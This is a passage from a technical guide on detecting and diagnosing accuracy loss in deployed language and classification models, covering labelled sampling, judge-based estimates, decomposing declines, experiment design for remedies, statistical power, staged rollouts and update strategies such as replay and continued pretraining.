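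Accuracy can also fall without triggering an alarm. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that monitoring inputs cannot detect a change in the correct answers if the inputs stay the same. Confidence and consistency are also unreliable signals, because a model can repeat the same mistake. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08 over 100-turn dialogues, while a measure of its stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

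Retraining at every alarm is hard to justify. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) examined 29 combinations of models, detectors and data streams. More correct alarms went with higher error in 12 of them and with lower error in only two. Evidence from real deployments is scarce. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool, and only nine had evaluated it in live production. Signals that need no labels are most useful for deciding which traffic to label.

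### Labelling a sample of live traffic

The direct way to check whether accuracy has fallen is to have people label a random sample of recent inputs and compare their labels with the model's outputs. For a sample of n inputs with accuracy p, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% accuracy, 400 labels give a margin of 3.9 points and 1,600 give 2 points. A comparison of two samples includes the error from both. With 400 labels at release and 400 now, a 6-point fall from 86% to 80% has a margin of 5.2 points, so the team could only just detect it.

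A team can label more of the inputs it expects the model to get wrong, as long as it corrects for this when estimating accuracy. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) recommends using the model's confidence to choose the sample, but not as an estimate of accuracy. For example, if the model has low confidence on 10% of traffic, the team might label 200 inputs from that group and 200 from the rest. If accuracy is 60% in the low-confidence group and 90% in the rest, weighting each group by its share of traffic gives an overall accuracy of 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 90% = 87%. The unweighted accuracy on all 400 inputs would be 75%.

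A language model acting as a judge can grade many more answers than people can, but the team still needs human labels to correct its mistakes. Suppose that, on the human-labeled answers, the judge approves 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If it approves 77% of live answers, their true accuracy is (77 − 20) / (95 − 20) = 76%. Some other corrections assume that a fixed share of approved answers is correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that these give wrong estimates when accuracy changes, which is when a team needs them. With this judge, the share of approved answers that are correct would drop from 97% to 94% as accuracy fell from 86% to 76%. The judge's error rates can also change on new kinds of text. The production system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) therefore sends a random sample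 of each day's items to human reviewers.

Labels that are a by-product of normal work can be misleading. Suppose 95% of the messages a spam filter blocks are spam. If reviewers check only blocked messages, they will keep finding that the filter is right 95% of the time, even after a new scam starts to get through. They need a random sample that includes messages the filter let through.

Delayed labels cause a similar problem. A bank may learn of fraud only when a customer disputes a charge, and of a loan default only months after making the loan. Among recent loans, the bank has outcomes only for those that ended early, which may not be typical. Leest and colleagues left the most recent loans out of their tests for this reason. A team that can't wait can at least compare months fairly, for instance by scoring March and April on the labels that arrived within 30 days.

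### Splitting the fall into parts

Once the team has labels, it can work out how much of the fall comes from a change in the mix of inputs. Suppose that at release a model is 90% accurate on topic A and 70% accurate on topic B. If 80% of the traffic is about A and 20% about B, overall accuracy is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86%. Later the traffic is split evenly. If accuracy on each topic had not changed, overall accuracy would be 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 70 = 80%, but the team observes 76%. Of the 10-point fall, 6 points come from the change in mix and 4 from lower accuracy within topics.

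For any number of topics, the calculation is:

fall = Σ (old share − new share) × old accuracy + Σ new share × (old accuracy − new accuracy)

The first sum gives the 6 points and the second gives the 4. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses the same split for average error, with individual inputs in place of topics.

The result depends on the order of the steps. Suppose accuracy within topics fell only on A, from 90% to 82%. With the old mix, that alone would have lowered overall accuracy by 6.4 points to 79.6%, leaving 3.6 points for the change in mix. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) handles this with Shapley values, which average each cause's contribution over all possible orders. Here the averages are 4.8 points for the mix and 5.2 for the fall within topics. Changing the mix first is easier to explain, but a team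 that does this should use the same order every time.

Accuracy can fall within a topic even if the correct answers haven't changed, because the topic may now include a harder kind of message that the old data lacked. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, separate these two causes by comparing old and new labels only on inputs that are common in both periods. To find such inputs, they train a classifier to tell old from new and give the most weight to those it can't tell apart. Their method splits a fall into three parts, and they suggest remedies for each: reweighting the old data if familiar inputs that the model already found hard have become more common; collecting new labels or adding information to the input if outcomes have changed for similar inputs; and collecting and training on new examples if accuracy is poor on inputs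 that were rare or absent in training.

Average accuracy can also hide a large fall in one group. Singh and colleagues' method searches for groups of inputs on which accuracy has dropped by more than a chosen amount. They applied it to a model that predicted which patients would return to hospital. Accuracy was 6.1% lower at a second hospital, but 15.4% lower in one group that made up 42% of its patients. The method identified the number of emergency visits as a likely cause, and the researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this number differently. After they corrected the difference, the change in inputs no longer caused a significant drop in any group. The method works best on data in named columns. It detected drops in accuracy on a set of online comments, but someone would have to define meaningful features of the text before it could explain them.

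### What drives falls in text tasks

The most direct evidence on why accuracy falls on social media text comes from older models. In *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024) fine-tuned ten models of up to 354 million parameters on five Twitter tasks. For each task, they compared training on older tweets with training on an equally large set that included tweets from the test period.

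| Task | Average points lost with older tweets |
|---|---|
| Detecting hate speech | 4.5 |
| Marking names | 2.4 |
| Deciding what a name refers to | 1.7 |
| Classifying topics | 0.8 |
| Classifying sentiment | −0.1 |

The researchers concluded that new names and events caused most of the loss. Both naming tasks depend on them directly, and many of the hate-speech tweets were about contestants on one television cooking show. In the task of deciding what a name refers to, all 30 training runs got the same 44 tweets wrong with older data and right with data from the test period. Some of those tweets were about television series on air at the time. These results support the explanation, but the researchers didn't test it, for example by replacing the names.

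The share of hateful tweets also differed between the two training sets. When the researchers made it equal, the average advantage of newer data for hate speech shrank from 5.2% to 3.1%. They did this by removing examples, which may itself have caused part of the reduction. Models whose pretraining text covered the test period lost about as much on the naming tasks as models with older text. That differs from Liu and Ritter's result with ELMo, so a team can't assume that new names require new pretraining text.

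A change in the mix of labels can cause much of the fall in a model's score. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) trained a word-count classifier to detect fake news on some topics and tested it on others. Its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.81. When Verma resampled the test articles to restore the original proportion of fake ones, the score rose to 0.94, so about three-quarters of the fall came from the label mix and a decision threshold that no longer suited it. DistilBERT, a small language model, scored only 0.69 even with the original proportion. A new threshold might therefore recover most of the word-count classifier's loss, while DistilBERT would need different training data.

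### Signs of attack

Attackers want a particular error, such as spam that passes as legitimate mail, so the errors they cause are usually of one kind. Other signs of an attack are bursts of nearly identical messages, odd spellings of words typical of spam, errors that come from a few accounts, and a fall that begins soon after the team updates its filter. Any of these signs can also appear without an attack. To test for one, the team can undo the suspected trick, for example by changing "v.ia.g.ra" back to "viagra", and run the message again. If the model now classifies it correctly, the alteration caused the error. The test is less useful against software that rewrites whole emails, like the phishing toolkit that Udinmwen describes, because there may be no original wording to restore.

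A random sample can easily miss an attack. If an attack makes up 1% of traffic, a sample of 400 will contain about four examples, and overall accuracy will fall by at most one point even if the model gets every one wrong. The team should also examine user complaints and clusters of similar messages, but keep them out of its estimate of overall accuracy.

### An example of monitoring in production

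Kasundra, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Monitoring and Retraining Language Models in Real-World Applications*, tested a complete monitoring routine at Thomson Reuters, which publishes legal information. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to assign 35 labels to legal documents from 1990 to 2018, then simulated deployment on documents from 2019 and 2020. Each week they scored the model on the previous four weeks of documents, which in-house editors had labelled. A score 5% below the test score counted as a breach, and four breaches in a row triggered retraining. For a model with a test score of 80%, the threshold would be 76%.

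With the best of the 12 strategies, this rule led to 11 retrainings and an average score of 76.6. The same strategy on a fixed six-month schedule led to three retrainings and a score of 74.4. Much of the 2.2-point gain may come from the extra retrainings rather than their timing. In another comparison, the rule and the schedule each led to three retrainings, and the rule scored only one point higher.

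The rule is simple and uses real labels, but it has two weaknesses. Each week's documents stay in the score for four checks, so one very bad week could cause all four breaches. The rule also has no step for finding the cause of a low score before retraining. Between the first breach and the fourth, a team could rerun its frozen test and examine the errors.

### From cause to remedy

The table lists the remedies worth testing for each cause. A fall may have several causes, so the team should repair faults in the system before measuring the rest.

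| Likely cause | Evidence for it | Remedies worth testing |
|---|---|---|
| Software, prompt or settings changed | Frozen test falls, then recovers when the team restores the old version | Revert or fix the change |
| Provider changed the model | Frozen test falls with the team's own software unchanged | Use a fixed model version, adapt the prompt or switch models |
| Data pipeline broke | Raw inputs look normal but the model receives missing or altered values | Repair the pipeline |
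| Label guidelines or judge changed | New labels or grades for old examples differ from the saved ones | Correct the scoring; if the new standard is right, relabel and fine-tune |
| More of the familiar but hard inputs | Mix has changed, accuracy within each topic is steady | Reweight the training data, add examples of the hard topics or increase capacity |
| Proportions of labels changed | Score recovers when the team restores the old proportions | Adjust the threshold or the model's probabilities |
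| New names, topics or wording | Errors are concentrated on inputs unlike the training data | Fine-tune on recent examples, continue pretraining or add retrieval |
| Correct answers changed | The same inputs now have different labels | Replace outdated labels and fine-tune; use retrieval for facts |
| Attack | One-sided errors that disappear when the team undoes an alteration | Clean up the text, train on attacks or reserve parameters for them |
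| No lasting loss | Fall is within the margin of error, or a newly trained model finds the same inputs just as hard | None; keep monitoring and label a larger sample if the result matters |

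## Designing a test that can show a remedy works

A team should compare a remedy for lost accuracy with the refresh baseline, which is the same model updated in the ordinary way on the most recent data. Even a remedy that suits the cause of the loss may beat the old model but do no better than this baseline.

Ordinary training is a strong baseline. *Wild-Time* (2022) tested 13 approaches on six tasks whose data changed over time and found none consistently more robust than ordinary training.

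For a fair comparison, both models need the same data, training cutoff, computing budget and tuning effort. The test data must come from after the cutoff, and nobody may have used them to make choices. If the cutoff is the end of June, the steps are:

1. Train both models on the same examples, all from June or earlier.
2. Tune both on a held-out part of those examples, with the same number of trials.
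3. Fix everything that affects the output, including prompts and decision thresholds.
4. Score both models on the same examples from July onwards, and report every period.

### What each control prevents

If the remedy is trained on more data than the baseline, any gain may come from the extra examples. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared training on one mathematical skill with training on two, while varying how many parameters the training could change. For algebra and calculus, adding the second skill lowered accuracy by 16.5 points with the fewest parameters and raised it by up to 9.1 points with more. But the combined set had twice as many examples. When both sets had 622 examples, the differences shrank to between −2.8 and −0.1 points, and the apparent effect of capacity disappeared.

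A later training cutoff can produce an even larger false gain. In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova trained the same sentiment classifier on equal numbers of Amazon reviews from different periods. On reviews from 2016–2018, the version trained on 2001–2003 reviews had an F1 score of 42.8, and the version trained on 2013–2015 reviews had 64.7. A remedy with no effect would have appeared to add about 22 points if it had been applied to the newer version and compared with the older one.

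A remedy can also score higher simply because it used more computation. In *Forget Forgetting* (2025), plain fine-tuning took about 137 minutes and reached an average score of 0.35 over eight tasks. The best version of replay scored 0.40 but took about 351 minutes. Before crediting replay with the gain, a team should test plain fine-tuning with the same amount of time. If the remedy is meant to save computation, the team can instead compare how much computation each method needs to reach the same accuracy. Verwimp and Hacohen did this for image tasks in *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) and found that continued training could match the accuracy of retraining from scratch up to 2.7 times faster.

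Researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the baseline. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) examined claims that new optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights, train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one. Tuning only the standard optimizer's learning rate in a widely copied recipe made it up to twice as fast. Once they had tuned every optimizer well, no new one was more than 1.4 times as fast as the standard one. Using identical settings for both methods doesn't make the comparison fair, because even similar optimizers can need very different settings. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) recommends that researchers publish the range of settings to search and a tuning procedure, ideally one suited to the user's budget. Both models should also finish training before the test, because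 Wen and colleagues found that rankings can reverse during training.

Using the test data to choose a model raises its score even if the training method stays the same. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) tested models on kinds of image, or domains, that were not in their training data. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy when the researchers chose settings using the training domains, and 68.9% when they used the test domain. A developer who has no future data could not get the extra 1.9 points. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that, on one of these image tests, most of the gains from specialised methods disappeared when researchers stopped using the test domain to choose models.

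Test data from the wrong period can change which method ranks first. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025) compared methods for predicting how content spreads through networks. Replacing a random split with a chronological one changed the top-ranked method on one of four datasets.

Tuning on the newest months before the cutoff keeps those months out of training. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) found that, for tabular data, holding out the latest examples for tuning generally gave worse results than holding out a random sample. A team can reduce the problem by choosing the settings first and then retraining both models on all the data up to the cutoff.

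### Falling accuracy and the benefit of newer data

Agarwal and Nenkova distinguish "temporal deterioration", in which a fixed model scores lower on later data, from "temporal domain adaptation", in which retraining on newer data raises the score on a given test period. Deterioration appears along a row of the drift matrix, and adaptation appears down a column.

Their results for RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, show why the difference matters. The scores are F1 out of 100. The oldest model trained on the earliest period in each dataset, and the newest trained on the second-to-last period.

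| Task | Oldest model, next period | Oldest model, last period | Newest model, last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking names in tweets | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| Classifying sentiment in reviews | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Restoring capital letters in news | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| Assigning news articles to sections | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |

The old model's score on tweets and reviews rose over time, yet retraining still improved it. On capitalization, the old model lost 3.1 points and retraining recovered only 1.2. A team therefore can't predict how much retraining will help from how far the old model's score has fallen.

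Agarwal and Nenkova tested models of at most 355 million parameters, so their results are dated. They also chose tasks whose correct answers don't change over time, so the results provide little evidence about outdated facts. Their advice on experiments is still useful.

They recommend testing every combination of training and test period, because a single test year may be unusual. For example, Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017, so tweets from 2018 were longer and contained more names. One of their methods, which added a round of pretraining on recent text between two rounds of fine-tuning, looked effective on tweets from 2019 alone, but its effect was inconsistent when they tested it on all the years.

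They also recommend tuning on data from the training period, since tuning on the test year could exaggerate the benefit of an update, and trying a method on several representations, meaning the pretrained models that turn text into numbers. When the task was marking names, their extra round of pretraining raised the average score by 0.84 points with BERT but lowered it by 0.84 with RoBERTa. Self-labelling, in which a model labels recent text and a new model trains on those labels along with the old ones, raised the score by 2.27 points with BERT and 1.79 with RoBERTa.

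Two other recommendations from Agarwal and Nenkova now need more caution. They considered it desirable, but not essential, for the pretraining text to come from a different period than the test data, because their results were similar either way. Liu and Ritter later found that newer pretraining text removed most of one tagger's loss on recent news, so a team should at least match the pretraining dates of the two models. Agarwal and Nenkova also suggested using small models if computation is limited, which is reasonable for early experiments, but gains can shrink as models grow. In Wen and colleagues' tests, the best optimizers' advantage fell from 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. The final comparison should therefore use the model size that the team will deploy.

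### Testing whether the slope is flatter

In this hypothetical example, both remedies beat the baseline in the third year, but only one has a flatter slope:

| Years after cutoff | Refresh baseline | Remedy with a higher level | Remedy with a flatter slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 93% | 90% |
| 1 | 86% | 89% | 88% |
| 2 | 82% | 85% | 86% |
| 3 | 78% | 81% | 84% |

A team that tested only in the third year would find gains of 3 and 6 points, without knowing whether either remedy had slowed the decline. It can separate level from slope with a regression:

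accuracy = a + b·R + c·t + d·(R × t)

Here t is the number of years since the cutoff, and R is 1 for the remedy and 0 for the refresh baseline. At the cutoff, the baseline's level is a and the remedy's advantage is b. The baseline changes by c per year, and the interaction term, d, is the remedy's slope minus the baseline's. In the table, the remedy with the higher level has b = 3 and d = 0, while the one with the flatter slope has b = 0 and d = 2. A claim that a remedy slows the decline requires a positive d with a confidence interval that excludes zero.

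If both models answer the same questions in each period, the team can subtract the baseline's accuracy from the remedy's and fit the line b + d·t to the difference. The subtraction cancels any change in difficulty that affects both models equally.

*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) used this approach on models trained on the language recorded around individual children. Each model's advantage over comparison models, measured on later speech from the same child's surroundings, shrank by 0.038 bits per word each month (95% interval 0.022 to 0.058). The researchers could not tell whether time itself was the cause, because the children were also getting older. A team that tests only one training cutoff, and so has a single row of the drift matrix, similarly cannot tell whether a decline comes from elapsed time or from something else that changed over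 the same period.

The team should also choose the scale for measuring lost accuracy before the test. Suppose the baseline's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% and the remedy's from 95% to 89%. The remedy lost 6 points rather than 10, so its slope looks flatter. But its error rate more than doubled, from 5% to 11%, while the baseline's doubled, from 10% to 20%. In a regression on the log-odds of a correct answer, the remedy would decline slightly faster than the baseline. If the team cares about the number of extra errors, percentage points are the better scale.

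Researchers who study image models face the same difficulty. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) notes that models can score higher on shifted data simply because they are more accurate overall. Researchers therefore measure "effective robustness", the accuracy on shifted data beyond what the score on the original data predicts. Shi, Carlini and Balashankar (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, found that this measure can mislead when the original test suits only some of the models. CLIP-like models, which learn from images with captions, seemed unusually robust when ImageNet was the only original test. Their advantage diminished when the researchers also controlled for accuracy on data like the models' training data. For the same reason, a team should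 measure each model's accuracy on data like its training data, from the period of its cutoff.

### Repeating the training and the test

Scores vary between training runs because a random seed determines the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. If a team reports the best of five runs for the remedy and a single run for the baseline, the remedy will appear about 1.2 points better on average even if it does nothing. The team should train both models with the same number of seeds and compare the average scores.

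A few seeds may not be enough to show that a remedy works. Chen and colleagues tested whether it matters which of two mathematical skills a model learns first. The largest effect among six pairs of skills, averaged over three seeds, was −6.2 points. Two repeats of the whole experiment gave +1.0 and −1.5. In two of the six pairs, the sign changed between repeats. The largest of several results tends to be one that noise has exaggerated, so a team that has tried many remedies should repeat the entire comparison for the winner.

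Sampling more answers per problem can remove some of this noise without extra training. Chen and colleagues scored each problem on four sampled answers, and this sampling accounted for 86% of the variance between seeds. They calculated that sampling 16 answers would reduce the smallest difference they could reliably detect from 3.3 points to 1.9. More answers would not remove the larger differences between repeats of the whole experiment.

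More seeds also can't make up for too few test questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question, from data noise, the variation in scores between different sets of questions. Repeated runs on the same questions reveal only prediction noise. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two models that each score around 50% must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant if the team compares only their overall scores. Comparing the models question by question and averaging several answers reduces the required gap to 2–4 points.

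Related questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for links between questions on the same passage tripled the standard error. Similarly, hundreds of copies of one scam in a spam test provide little more information than one copy. Software such as *evalci* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole groups of related examples.

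When a team tests whether a remedy will improve future accuracy, its sample size is the number of periods tested. Ten thousand messages from July can give a precise result for July, but a team can't learn much from them about how the gain varies from month to month. A remedy with no effect would still appear to help in every one of five independent periods, or to hurt in every one, about 6% of the time. With six periods, the figure is 3%. A team that considers only whether the remedy helped or hurt in each period therefore needs at least six periods, with the same result in all of them, to reach the usual 5% threshold. Agarwal and Nenkova used periods as their sample, testing ten differences between periods rather than thousands of individual texts. Even ten overstates the number of independent observations, because many of the differences shared a test period or a model.

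A regression on individual answers needs the same care. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted one to 285,000 answers from 19 models on 15,000 questions, and accounted for the repeated use of the same models and questions. To test a slope, a team should also let the gap between the remedy and the baseline vary by period and by training run. Otherwise, the interval for d will be too narrow.

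The team can check its whole procedure by comparing the refresh baseline with a second copy trained from a different seed. If the procedure often finds a statistically significant difference between the two copies, its error bars are too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar null test on two samples from the same model.

### How many labelled examples a test needs

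Suppose the refresh baseline is 80% accurate and the remedy is 82% accurate. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the power of the test) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none (the significance level). The number of test examples it needs depends on how often exactly one of the two models is right.

If the remedy fixes 6% of cases and breaks 4%, the models differ on s = 10% of cases, and the gain is g = 2%. For a paired test, in which both models process the same examples, the number needed is:

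n = (1.96√s + 0.842√(s − g²))² / g² ≈ 1,960

If the team tests each model on a separate sample, it needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.82 × 0.18) / 0.02² ≈ 6,040 for each model

The paired test needs 1,960 labelled examples in total, compared with about 12,080 for the separate samples. Pairing helps because similar models tend to get the same cases right. The more often they differ, the more examples the team needs to detect the same 2-point gain:

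| Cases fixed | Cases broken | Examples for a paired test |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 780 |
| 6% | 4% | 1,960 |
| 11% | 9% | 3,920 |

The standard paired test for right-or-wrong answers is McNemar's test. Its statistic is the squared difference between the number of cases the remedy fixed and the number it broke, divided by the sum of the two numbers. With 118 fixed and 78 broken, the statistic is 40² / 196 = 8.2, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at 5%. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact conditional version and the version with a continuity correction have considerably less power than the version used here.

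Statistically significant gains on small tests are also exaggerated, because only an unusually large difference will be significant. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) estimated that a popular test with 1,725 examples could reliably detect improvements of at least about 1.6 points over the best model of the time, but the improvements researchers had claimed on it averaged 0.6 points.

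Detecting a change in slope takes more data. A team needs about 3,900 examples in each of two periods to detect that a remedy's advantage grew from 0 to 2 points between them, if the models still differ on 10% of cases. All these numbers are minimums, because they do not allow for variation between training runs or for gains that differ unpredictably from one period to the next.

Testing many remedies raises the risk of a false success. If a team tests ten useless remedies independently at the 5% level, it has a 40% chance of finding at least one that seems to help. *evalci* can correct for this across every comparison, including any the team would prefer not to report.

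### Testing claims about attacks

The team should test a defence on whole types of attack that were left out of its training data. A random split of known attacks puts the same tricks in both the training and test sets, so it is a poor test of whether the defence works against new ones. For example, the team could train a filter on messages with misspelled words, then test it on text hidden in images or on scams that another model has rewritten.

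Once the defence is final, the team should also tell its testers how it works, including any rule that decides which inputs get special treatment, and let them look for new attacks. Attacks that worked on the old model may fail on the new one simply because nobody adapted them. The testers should spend the same time and number of attempts on the refresh baseline, or the defence may look stronger only because they attacked it less.

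The team should also check that altered messages still do what the attacker wants, and that the defence doesn't block legitimate messages. Even if 300 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 1%, and it could be higher for attacks nobody tried.

### From the offline test to live use

A team can first run the new model in shadow mode, where it processes copies of live inputs but users receive only the old model's answers. In the earlier example, the two models differ on 10% of cases. If there are only two possible labels, such as spam and legitimate, the new model has neither corrected nor introduced an error in the cases where the models agree. The team can therefore run 1,960 messages through both models and label only the 196 or so on which they disagree. It still needs to label a random sample of the rest to estimate overall accuracy.

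Shadow mode can't show how a new model handles a conversation shaped by its own answers, because the user's next message responds to the old model's answer. It also can't show how attackers would adapt to the new model, because they see only the old model's decisions. If the new model can send emails or change files, the team must block those actions during the shadow run.

The next step is a staged release, for example to 1% of users, then 10%, 50% and everyone. The team should assign users at random and keep the old model running for the others, so that a change in the traffic affects both groups. The groups receive different inputs, so the test is no longer paired, and detecting a 2-point difference would take about 6,040 labelled examples from each group. The 1% stage is therefore mainly useful for finding serious faults, such as crashes or a sudden rise in complaints.

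At each stage, the team should count the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, as well as the net gain. With 100,000 messages a day, a model that fixes 6% and breaks 4% corrects 6,000 errors and introduces 4,000. Users who relied on those 4,000 answers may care more about losing them than about the improvement elsewhere. Some errors matter more than others, so the team should keep a list of cases that must never fail and stop the release if the new model gets one wrong.

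The team should write its rollback rule before the release begins. For example, the rule might be to restore the old model if the new one fails a case on the must-pass list or has a significantly higher error rate at any of five scheduled checks. Testing at the 5% level every day would eventually produce a false alarm, but five checks at the 1% level keep the overall risk of one to 5% or less. The team should save the old model's prompt, thresholds and document index along with its weights, because nobody has tested the old weights with a new prompt.

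## Training on recent data

An ordinary update on recent data is both a remedy and the refresh baseline that other remedies have to beat. Developers update a model in three ways, which differ in the data they need and how much of the old model they keep.

### The three ordinary updates

Fine-tuning on recent labels changes the model least. The team samples recent inputs, labels them under its current guidelines and usually mixes in some older labelled examples. It then trains the model, starting from the existing weights, to give the correct labels a higher probability. Labelling often accounts for most of the cost.

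Continued pretraining needs no new labels. The team collects text from after the training cutoff, removes low-quality pages and near-duplicates, and resumes training the pretrained model to predict the next token. It normally uses a lower learning rate than in the original training, so that each step changes the weights less. It then repeats the fine-tuning, because a pretrained model can't yet do the task.

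To retrain from scratch, a team pools the old and new text, pretrains a new model on all of it from random weights, and fine-tunes that model. Since nothing carries over from the old weights, the team can also change the network's design or its vocabulary of tokens. But it has to spend the compute for a full pretraining run again.

### What replay trades off

Both kinds of update that start from existing weights can cause forgetting. Replay limits it by adding old data to the training objective:

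L_total = L_new + λ L_replay

Training minimises L_new + λL_replay, where L_new is the model's average loss on new data, L_replay is its average loss on a sample of old data, and λ sets how much the old data count. If a change to the weights lowers the loss on new text by 0.05 and raises the loss on old text by 0.02, the total changes by −0.05 + 0.02λ, so the change reduces the total only if λ is below 2.5. When λ is zero, the total doesn't penalise the loss of old abilities, and when λ is very large, the model barely learns from the new text.

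Teams often set λ through the mix of training data. If a share α of the training tokens is new and every token counts equally, λ is the ratio of old tokens to new, (1 − α)/α. Half new and half old text gives λ = 1, and 10% new text gives λ = 9. With a fixed training budget, replaying more old text also means training on fewer new tokens.

Replay does not always help much. In *Lifelong Pretraining*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa on research papers from four fields in turn, starting with biomedicine, and then fine-tuned it on tasks from each field. On two biomedical tasks, the average score was 80.8 without replay and 81.4 with it. Distillation, which replaces L_replay with a penalty for outputs that differ from those of the model's previous version, reached 82.3. But it took about 70% longer to train than the version without replay, and the researchers found that its gains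 depended on that extra computation.

### Recent labels against recent text

In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021), Luu, Khashabi and colleagues compared training on recent labelled data with training on recent unlabelled text. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on eight tasks involving tweets, scientific papers, news and restaurant reviews. For each task, they kept the training sets about the same size in every period and averaged the results of five runs.

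The losses varied widely by task. Over five years, the F1 score for identifying a politician's party from a tweet fell by as much as 40 points, while the score for predicting a reviewer's star rating fell by about one. The average loss for each step in time between training and test data was 7.7 points for party, 5.5 for identifying a news article's publisher and 0.3 for star ratings. Losses also differed between tasks on the same kind of text, as the score for deciding whether a name in a tweet referred to a person, place or organisation fell by only 1.0 point per step.

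Luu and colleagues then continued pretraining GPT-2 on unlabelled text from either the earliest or the latest period before fine-tuning it. Jin and colleagues ran a similar test with RoBERTa, using tweets from 2014 to 2020. The table shows scores on the latest period in each study. The metrics differ between tasks, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Old labels | Old labels, extra old text | Old labels, extra recent text | Recent labels, no extra text |
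|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician's party (Luu and colleagues) | 48.4 | 47.5 | 50.8 | 78.0 |
| Type of scientific term (Luu and colleagues) | 57.2 | 66.4 | 66.8 | 72.5 |
| Hashtag of a tweet (Jin and colleagues) | 39.3 | 44.3 | 43.4 | 56.4 |
| Emoji in a tweet (Jin and colleagues) | 12.0 | 13.4 | 13.0 | 24.4 |

Recent labels helped most in all four tasks. For the politicians' tweets, recent text added 2.4 points and recent labels added 29.6. Extra text was useful for scientific terms and hashtags, but its date made little difference. Old scientific papers helped almost as much as recent ones, and tweets from 2014 helped slightly more than tweets from 2020. The models seem to have benefited from training on more scientific text or more tweets, rather than on newer text.

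*Lifelong Pretraining* reports that training on four years of tweets in sequence improved results on later data. With labels from 2014, that model scored 44.0 on hashtags from 2020, compared with 39.3 for the original RoBERTa. But RoBERTa trained only on tweets from 2014 scored 44.3. The best distillation method reached 45.4, which is 1.1 points higher, so only about one point of the gain might come from keeping the model current.

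The date of the text sometimes matters more, as it did for Liu and Ritter's tagger. Luu and colleagues found that recent text added 4.0 points on restaurant reviews, while old text added 1.8.

The party result probably overstates the benefit of new labels. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in the 2015 data, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. Some of the 29.6 points may come from this change in the label mix, which a team could partly correct for by adjusting the decision threshold.

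Recent labels also help models newer than GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to identify the type of weakness behind a software vulnerability, using a fixed number of expert labels drawn either from all earlier years or only from the latest one. Labels from the latest year gave higher average accuracy on the following year's vulnerabilities in all 20 combinations of test year and number of labels, by 2.63 points on average. This supports choosing recent examples when a team labels more data. It doesn't show that the team should discard the old labels it has, because both training sets were the same size.

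*Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), a study of Ukrainian court decisions, found that scores fell by up to 27.2 points when models trained on earlier decisions were applied to later ones. Fine-tuning on each period in date order raised the score on the newest period by up to 19.0 points and preserved accuracy on the older periods. The updated models had seen labels from more periods than the single-period models, so the gain isn't due purely to recency.

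### Updating on ten years of web pages

No set of labels covers everything people will ask a general-purpose model, so the main choice is between continued pretraining and retraining from scratch. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) compared the two using 114 monthly snapshots of the web from May 2013 to July 2024. They pretrained a model with 3 billion parameters on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then updated it once for each of the other 113 months, using the same number of tokens for each update. They chose the training settings using only the first ten months.

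The alternative was to train a new model from scratch about every two years, seven in all. The table compares the methods by their excess loss over a model trained from scratch on all the months. A negative number means the method beat that model.

| Method | Total training tokens | Older months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
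| Half new, half old | 440 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Half new, half old, with a falling learning rate | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Equal shares from every month so far | 440 billion | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Retraining about every two years | 1,160 billion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

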